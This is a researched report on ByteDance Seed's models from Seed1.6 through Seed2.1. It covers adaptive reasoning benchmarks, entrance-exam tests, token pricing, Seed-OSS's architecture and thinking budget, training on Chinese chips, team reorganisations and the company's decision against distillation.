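Version 2 reasoned on 53.3% of queries and kept 87% of the benefit of reasoning on all of them. Reasoning on the same share of queries chosen at random would give a score of about 56.9%, so the model's choices of when to reason added about 6 points.

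Version 2 badly misjudged when to reason on some benchmarks, which its average score does not show. On KOR-Bench, which tests reasoning with unfamiliar rules, it reasoned on 45% of the questions and scored 52.1%, compared with 62.8% for the model that always reasoned. On AIME 2025 it reasoned every time and scored 75.7%, almost 6 points above the always-reasoning model. When the researchers instructed version 2 to reason on every query, its average rose to 65.3%. The method had therefore not damaged the model's ability to reason, and the model lost points in adaptive mode mainly because it skipped useful reasoning.

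The savings were much larger on a sample of real traffic, where most queries were presumably easier than benchmark questions. On mobile phones, version 2 reasoned on 3.18% of queries, and the average response fell 69%, from 377 tokens to 117. On personal computers, it reasoned on 12.5% of queries, and the average fell from 1,376 tokens to 405. The comparison covers response length and how often the model reasoned, but not how much quality users lost.

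Seed1.6 seems to reason more often than this earlier model. ByteDance Seed reports that Seed1.6 reasoned on 37% of questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 70% in its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Version 2 of the earlier model reasoned on only 27% of MMLU-Pro questions. On AIME and BeyondAIME, Seed1.6 reasoned on between 90% and 100% of questions. It does reason more often on harder tests, but the 3.18% figure is a poor guide to how often it reasons in ordinary use.

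Lou and colleagues acknowledged that a choice between full reasoning and none was crude. In October 2025 Volcano Engine gave Seed1.6 four reasoning levels, from minimal to high, a simpler control than the thinking budget in Seed-OSS. According to datayuan's *火山引擎发布豆包系列模型升级,披露日均tokens超30万亿* (2025), the company had found that deep thinking improved results by 31% on average but accounted for only 18% of use because of the delay and cost. The company said the low setting used 77.5% fewer output tokens than the old thinking mode, with no loss of quality.

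### The Gaokao and JEE tests

Seed also gave Seed1.6-Thinking two university entrance exams, to see how it handled unfamiliar questions.

The first was Shandong province's version of the 2025 Gaokao, China's national entrance exam, which is scored out of 750. Every candidate takes Chinese, mathematics and English. Seed calculated one total by adding three science subjects to these, and another by adding three humanities subjects. It compared its own model with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1.

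Software marked the multiple-choice and fill-in answers, and people checked the results. Two experienced exam graders from leading high schools marked the open-ended answers without knowing which model had written them. Seed gave every model full marks for the English listening section, which none of them took.

Seed1.6-Thinking came first in humanities with 683 points and second to Gemini in science with 648. Both scores were above past admission thresholds for most universities in Project 985, a government programme for leading institutions.

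The science ranking is less reliable than the human marking might suggest. DeepSeek R1 received only the text of the questions, while the other models also received the images, so R1 was at a disadvantage when a question depended on a diagram. Many chemistry and biology diagrams were also blurry, because Seed had taken unofficial copies of the papers from the internet. When Seed later repeated those two subjects with clearer images, Seed1.6-Thinking's science total rose to 676, but Gemini might have gained from clearer images too.

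The second exam was JEE Advanced, which selects students for the Indian Institutes of Technology. It consists of two three-hour papers in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and about 250,000 candidates qualify for it through an earlier exam. Seed gave the models the questions as images, had them answer each one five times, and followed the official marking rules, which deduct points for wrong answers.

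The best human candidate scored 332 and the tenth-best 317. According to Seed, both Seed1.6-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have placed in the top ten. Seed's model answered every mathematics question correctly in all five rounds, while Gemini was better at physics and chemistry.

ByteDance ran all these tests itself. Vercel, an American cloud company that sells access to Seed1.6, wrongly attributes Seed1.6-Thinking's exam results to Seed1.6 on its product page, *Seed 1.6*. The adaptive model may get similar results in FullCoT mode, but Seed did not report exam scores for that mode.

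### What Seed1.6 cost to use

At the launch, Volcano Engine introduced prices that rose with the length of the input. For inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, the most common range among business customers, it charged 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens, according to Securities Times's *使用成本降至三分之一 字节大模型战略升级* (2025). Using reasoning or images did not change the price per token.

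OhMyGPT's *ark-doubao-seed-1.6-250615*, a reseller's price list, gives the higher bands as well.

| Input length | Input, yuan per million tokens | Output, yuan per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 32,000 tokens | 0.8 | 8 |
| 32,000 to 128,000 | 1.2 | 16 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 2.4 | 24 |

The list also includes an output price of 2 yuan in the lowest band, probably for very short answers.

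ByteDance advertised a combined price of 2.6 yuan per million tokens, 63% below the 7 yuan that The Standard gives for both Doubao 1.5 and DeepSeek R1. The 2.6 yuan fits a ratio of three input tokens to one output token, since (3 × 0.8 + 8) ÷ 4 = 2.6. This price is reasonable for summarising a document but too low for difficult reasoning, where most tokens are output.

The comparison was also with ByteDance's earlier reasoning model. The general-purpose Doubao-1.5-pro had cost 2 yuan for output, at the same input price. After the price cuts of 2024, a customer who switched from it to Seed1.6 and left reasoning off could pay four times as much for each output token, although for a stronger model.

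Outside China, Vercel lists Seed1.6 at $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. At the June 2025 exchange rate, these were about 2.3 and 1.8 times the lowest prices in China.

Reasoning makes a much larger difference to the bill. At the international price, a query with 2,000 input tokens and a 500-token answer costs $0.0015, with $0.0005 for the input and $0.001 for the answer. If the model also writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning and the provider bills them as output, as is usual, the total is $0.0175, nearly 12 times as much.

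AdaCoT reduces the average cost. The model reasons on 37% of MMLU queries. If it reasoned at this length on the same share of such queries, the average cost would be about $0.0074, or 58% less than if it always reasoned. At its MMLU-Pro rate of 70%, the average would be about $0.0127, only 27% less.

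## Seed-OSS and the team's standing, August 2025 to December 2026

On 20 August 2025, two months after launching Seed1.6, ByteDance released Seed-OSS, a general-purpose language model that anyone can download. Its commercial Doubao models stayed closed. ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models* (2025) describes a dense model with 36 billion parameters, trained on 12 trillion tokens and intended mainly for international use. Seed-Coder, the team's earlier open release, was trained on half as many tokens. The Apache-2.0 licence lets companies modify Seed-OSS and build it into products without paying ByteDance (VentureBeat, 2025).

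The release consisted of two base models and an instruct model, which had further training in reasoning and following instructions.

### The memory needed for a long context

Seed-OSS has a context window of 512K tokens, twice that of Seed1.6. Filling it takes a lot of memory. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token, the model stores "keys" and "values" for every token so far. Each of its 64 layers has eight sets of them, called heads, with 128 numbers per key and 128 per value. At the usual two bytes per number, one token needs

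64 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB.

The stored keys and values for a full window of 524,288 tokens take 128 GiB. The parameters take another 67 GiB, so a single user with a full window needs at least three processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At 32,768 tokens, the keys and values take only 8 GiB. The model's 80 query heads, which look up the stored information, share eight key-value heads. Without sharing, the keys and values would take ten times as much memory.

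The instruct model scored 94.6% at 128K tokens on RULER, a test of finding and connecting information in long texts. ByteDance Seed published no score for longer texts, although the model's context window is 512K tokens.

### The thinking budget

Users of Seed-OSS can set a thinking budget, a limit on the tokens the model spends on reasoning before it answers. ByteDance Seed gives an example with a budget of 512 tokens:

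1. The user sends a mathematics problem with the budget, and the model starts to reason.
2. The model interrupts its reasoning with a note that it has used 129 tokens and has 383 left.
3. It carries on, and adds similar notes after 258 tokens, with 254 left, and after 393, with 119 left.
4. It notes that the budget has run out and starts its answer.

If the model finishes reasoning early, it answers without using the rest of its thinking budget. It learned in training to estimate the token counts itself. The sample code sets a separate cap on total output.

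ByteDance Seed recommends setting the reasoning budget to a multiple of 512 tokens, such as 1K, 4K or 16K, because the model was trained extensively on those values. A budget of 0 instructs the model to answer directly, and ByteDance Seed recommends using 0 instead of any other value below 512. With no budget set, the model can reason at any length.

Larger thinking budgets raised scores on AIME and on LiveCodeBench's programming problems, but scores on IFEval, an easier test of following instructions, only fluctuated. The user sets the thinking budget to control how much the model reasons. This differs from AdaCoT, the method in Seed1.6, which lets the model decide whether to reason at all.

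### Why there are two base models

Seed trained one base model with synthetic instruction data (machine-generated examples of tasks and responses) and the other without it. The data had very uneven effects.

| Test | Without synthetic data | With synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 61.3% | 81.7% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60.4% | 65.1% |
| MMLU | 84.8% | 84.9% |
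| SimpleQA | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| GPQA | 35.2% | 31.7% |

The GPQA loss may be due to chance, since 3.5 points is only seven of the 198 questions in the version used. The 20-point gain on MATH is far too large to be chance. It also puts Seed-OSS, a small open model, ahead of the Seed1.6 base model, which scored 72.9%. Without the synthetic data, Seed-OSS would have scored well below that.

The version without synthetic data gives researchers who study later training a cleaner starting point. If a team applies RL to a base model that was already trained on thousands of worked answers, and the model's mathematics score rises, the team cannot easily tell whether RL taught it something new or brought out what it had learned from those examples.

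Seed's own researchers used the stronger version when they wanted the best result. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained it for programming contests and tested it on 456 hard problems. They used RL to teach the model first to judge whether a given program was correct, then to write programs. The model reached about 38% accuracy with this warm-up, compared with a plateau of about 33% without it, using a similar number of tokens. The model with the warm-up kept improving when the researchers raised the maximum context from 90,000 to 120,000 tokens.

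They then trained a version to work in repeated rounds. It writes a solution, checks it eight times and revises it if any check fails. With up to 16 rounds in each of 16 parallel threads, the system solved about 61% of the problems, compared with 46% for OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. It used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem. A single thread reached 49% with 160,000 tokens, so the full system used about 47 times as many tokens to gain 12 points.

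### How the instruct model compared

The table gives the main results, in per cent, that ByteDance Seed published for the instruct model. OpenAI had released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, earlier the same month.

| Test | Seed-OSS | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-32B | Seed1.6-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 84.7 | 90.3 | 81.3 | 73.3 | 86.0 |
| BeyondAIME | 65.0 | 69.0 | 56.0 | 29.0 | 60.0 |
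| GPQA | 71.4 | 72.2 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 80.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.4 | 63.8 | 60.3 | 53.4 | 66.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | 56.0 | 60.7 | 31.0 | 23.4 | 41.8 |
| SimpleQA | 9.7 | 6.7 | 23.6 | 8.6 | 23.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1.45 | 1.74 | 0.87 | 0 | 1.16 |

Seed-OSS was clearly better than Qwen3-32B, the dense model closest to it in size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored higher than Seed-OSS on AIME 2024 and BeyondAIME in ByteDance's own table, although VentureBeat called Seed-OSS's results on both the best of any open model. OpenAI's model also scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, but that figure came from OpenAI and the test conditions may have differed.

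The comparison with Seed1.6-Thinking is more surprising, because that model has more than six times as many total parameters. Seed-OSS beat it by 5 points on BeyondAIME and by 14 on SWE-bench Verified with OpenHands, a framework in which the model explores the code and runs commands without a fixed sequence of steps. When both models followed a fixed workflow, Seed1.6-Thinking was slightly ahead, 48.4% to 47.0%. Seed-OSS had probably improved more at working as an agent than at fixing code.

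Seed-OSS did much worse than Seed1.6-Thinking on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, scoring 9.7% against 23.7%. Its smaller size may explain some of the difference, but Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is smaller still, scored almost as high as Seed1.6-Thinking.

These scores date from August 2025, when none of the models could solve even 2% of ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on it, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

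### Pre-training on Chinese chips

Zhu Wenjia, the team's first head, disclosed at a ByteDance scholarship ceremony on 3 December 2026 that Seed had pre-trained Seed-OSS on Chinese-made chips. The release had been more than 15 months earlier. *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (王, 2026) reproduces the speech.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the rules have changed several times. A Chinese company that can train only on American chips risks losing its supply. Running a finished model on domestic chips removes only part of that risk. Pre-training on them is harder, because thousands of chips may have to exchange results continually for weeks, and faults can stop the whole run.

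Seed-OSS was a substantial job. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

6 × 36 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

The same rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Seed-OSS therefore took roughly four fifths as much computation to train as DeepSeek-V3, one of the best-known Chinese models of the previous year.

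Zhu did not name the Chinese chips or give their number, the length of the run or its efficiency. Whether the method is practical depends on those details. If 10,000 chips each sustained 100 trillion useful operations a second, the run would take 30 days, but at a quarter of that speed it would take four months. For MegaScale, the training system ByteDance built in 2023, Zhu did give an efficiency figure of more than 55% of the hardware's theoretical maximum.

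The disclosure also covered only pre-training. Zhang and colleagues used 256 or 512 Nvidia A100 processors for most of their later RL experiments on Seed-OSS. Zhu said the experience would help Seed train larger models on the next generation of Chinese chips, which suggests ByteDance regards Seed-OSS as preparation for that work.

Other Chinese developers were moving in the same direction. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had rewritten part of its software for Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. One operation reached 98.5% of the chip's theoretical speed while the model was reading a user's input. That is impressive, but the figure covers only one step in running a model and is little evidence of how efficiently the chips train one.

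### From Seed1.8 to Seed2.1

ByteDance's commercial models moved from answering questions towards carrying out tasks. ByteDance Seed's *Official Release of Seed1.8* (18 December 2025) presents a model that can search, write code and operate software by looking at the screen. The model had three thinking modes and scored 67.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

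Seed2.0 followed on 14 February 2026 in three general sizes, Pro, Lite and Mini, with a separate model for code. ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) claims performance comparable to other leading models at about a tenth of the price. The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seed2.0 adds even more price pressure on Western AI models* lists Seed2.0 Pro at $0.47 per million input tokens and $2.37 per million output tokens. The price claim holds against Claude Opus 4.5, which cost more than ten times as much for both, but not against GPT-5.2, which cost about four times as much for input and six times as much for output.

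ByteDance raised its prices with Seed2.1, released on 23 June 2026. The Pro version, its best model, costs 6 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens, according to DoNews' *字节跳动上线豆包Seed 2.1系列大模型* (2026), and the Turbo version costs half as much. ByteDance had become famous for charging 0.8 yuan per million input tokens, its price for Doubao Pro in 2024 and for short inputs to Seed1.6 in 2025. Seed2.1 Pro's input price is 7.5 times that, though still low by American standards.

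ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026) emphasises office work and programming. It also describes "Seed for Seed", in which the model helps develop its successors by preparing training data, diagnosing weaknesses and improving the RL software, sometimes in tasks that last for days. The team acknowledged that Seed2.1 could still improve on the hardest open-ended tasks and research problems.

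### Departures and reorganisations

In the second half of 2025, during Seed2.0's development, training became unstable as the model grew, and several teams spent about three months changing its architecture and data, according to 雷峰网's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, which draws on reporting by the Chinese outlet LatePost. Gu Quanquan, a researcher who left in June 2026, said one reason for such delays was that some technical proposals went through months of discussion and testing before the team settled on what someone had suggested at the start.

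Wu Yonghui, who had come from Google to lead basic research, spoke one-on-one with more than 100 core researchers and found that groups worked poorly together. Wu shared data and code across the team and held progress meetings more often. In October 2025 Zhu began reporting to Wu instead of directly to ByteDance's chief executive, which ended the earlier uncertainty about who led the team.

A larger reorganisation came in August 2026. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) lists four new departments:

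- Pretrain Data, which combined data teams for text, code, images and speech;
- Horizon RL, which brought together some of the reinforcement-learning researchers;
- Product Posttrain-Work, for agents and business uses, under Qin Yujia;
- Product Posttrain-Chat, for consumer conversation, under Zhu.

The first two changes put people working on the same problem in one place, which was a sensible response to the trouble with Seed2.0. It is not yet clear whether these changes made training faster.

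Several prominent researchers left during this period, and some of the best-documented departures were from outside language modelling. Jiang Lu, a video-generation specialist, went to Apple in 2025. Zhou Chang, a former leader of Alibaba's Qwen, lost part of a wide portfolio in image and video research when Seed merged some vision-language work into the main language-model group. 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图* treated Zhou's departure as settled in November 2026, but 雷峰网 found conflicting accounts two weeks later. With about 1,000 people, Seed could probably absorb individual departures more easily than a start-up.

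TechNode also mentions reports that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, over 20 times the size of Seed1.6. The plan was at an early stage, and ByteDance had not announced a product. In December, Zhu confirmed only that the next model would be significantly larger.

### Seed among its Chinese rivals

In public use, ByteDance had recovered from the shock of DeepSeek R1. Doubao led the Chinese market with 155 million weekly users in early December 2025, according to QuestMobile figures in Caixin Global's *ByteDance Unveils Doubao 2.0 AI Model to Tackle Complex Tasks* (2026). By June 2026 the Doubao models were processing more than 180 trillion tokens a day, about 45 times the volume at the end of 2024, according to DataNorth's *ByteDance releases Seed 2.1 Pro and Seed 2.1 Turbo* (2026). It also cites an estimate from the research firm IDC that Volcano Engine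 had 49.5% of China's market for models sold through public clouds. That share excludes companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, so it understates the reach of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

Outside rankings also put Seed near the top. In February 2026, Seed2.0 ranked sixth on Text Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, and third on the equivalent leaderboard for images. A preview of Seed2.1 ranked eighth on a similar leaderboard for building web pages. Each leaderboard measures users' preferences in one kind of task, so these rankings do not show whether Seed was better overall than DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi, the model family of the start-up Moonshot AI.

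ByteDance has been less open with its Seed models than DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba have been with theirs. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released the weights of their main models, and Alibaba has released those of many versions of Qwen. ByteDance has released the weights of smaller models such as Seed-OSS, but BestHub's *Doubao Model 2.1 Launch* describes Seed2.1 as a service priced by the token, and LLM Reference's *Seed 2.1 Preview* lists its weights as unreleased, so customers cannot run it privately.

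ByteDance has shared more of its research. In late 2024 Seed proposed Hyper-Connections, which replace the single stream of information between a model's layers with several parallel ones. Zhu said this made an MoE model learn 1.8 times as fast, and that DeepSeek developed the idea further for its V4 model.

### The gap to the leaders and the case against distillation

In the speech that 王 reproduced, Zhu said ByteDance was still fairly far behind the "frontier labs", which 邓 and 张 say include OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies had started earlier, knew more and spent heavily. They had recognised the value of longer reasoning by the second half of 2024, and they progressed faster in programming than Seed had expected.

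They also had more data. Zhu cited industry estimates that they pre-trained on nearly 200 trillion tokens, about 17 times as many as Seed-OSS, and that at least half were synthetic. Producing 100 trillion good synthetic tokens might mean generating 1,000 trillion and discarding most of them. The Doubao models handled that many tokens in less than six days in June 2026. This comparison overstates ByteDance's capacity to generate data, because much of that traffic is input, which takes less compute to process, but it suggests that data quality is as much an obstacle as quantity.

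Zhu acknowledged that distillation was the easiest way to get a strong model within a few months, but ByteDance's leaders had ruled it out at an internal meeting in July 2026. Zhu gave two reasons. The first is that distillation will become less useful, because future models will do more of their reasoning in internal numbers and produce less readable text for others to copy.

The second is that distillation makes it hard to tell whether a team's own work is any good. A few trillion tokens of high-quality distilled data, added after pre-training, would quickly improve even a poorly pre-trained model. A team can partly avoid this by also testing a version without the distilled data, much as Seed did with the two base models of Seed-OSS. The lost experience is harder to make up for, because a team that copies another model's answers does not learn how that model's developers produced them,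 and so is poorly placed to go beyond them.

The policy is stricter than Seed's earlier practice. ByteDance said in January 2025 that it had trained Doubao-1.5-pro without data from other models, but four months later Seed-Coder's reasoning model learned partly from DeepSeek R1.

Zhu conceded that building everything independently could leave ByteDance in a very weak position, or harm it badly, if its technology fell behind. The company is taking that risk and has not invested in any other developer of general-purpose models. 邓 and 张 cite a May 2026 Bloomberg report that ByteDance's managers were considering capital spending of $70 billion that year and $100 billion in 2027, about four times the 2025 level.
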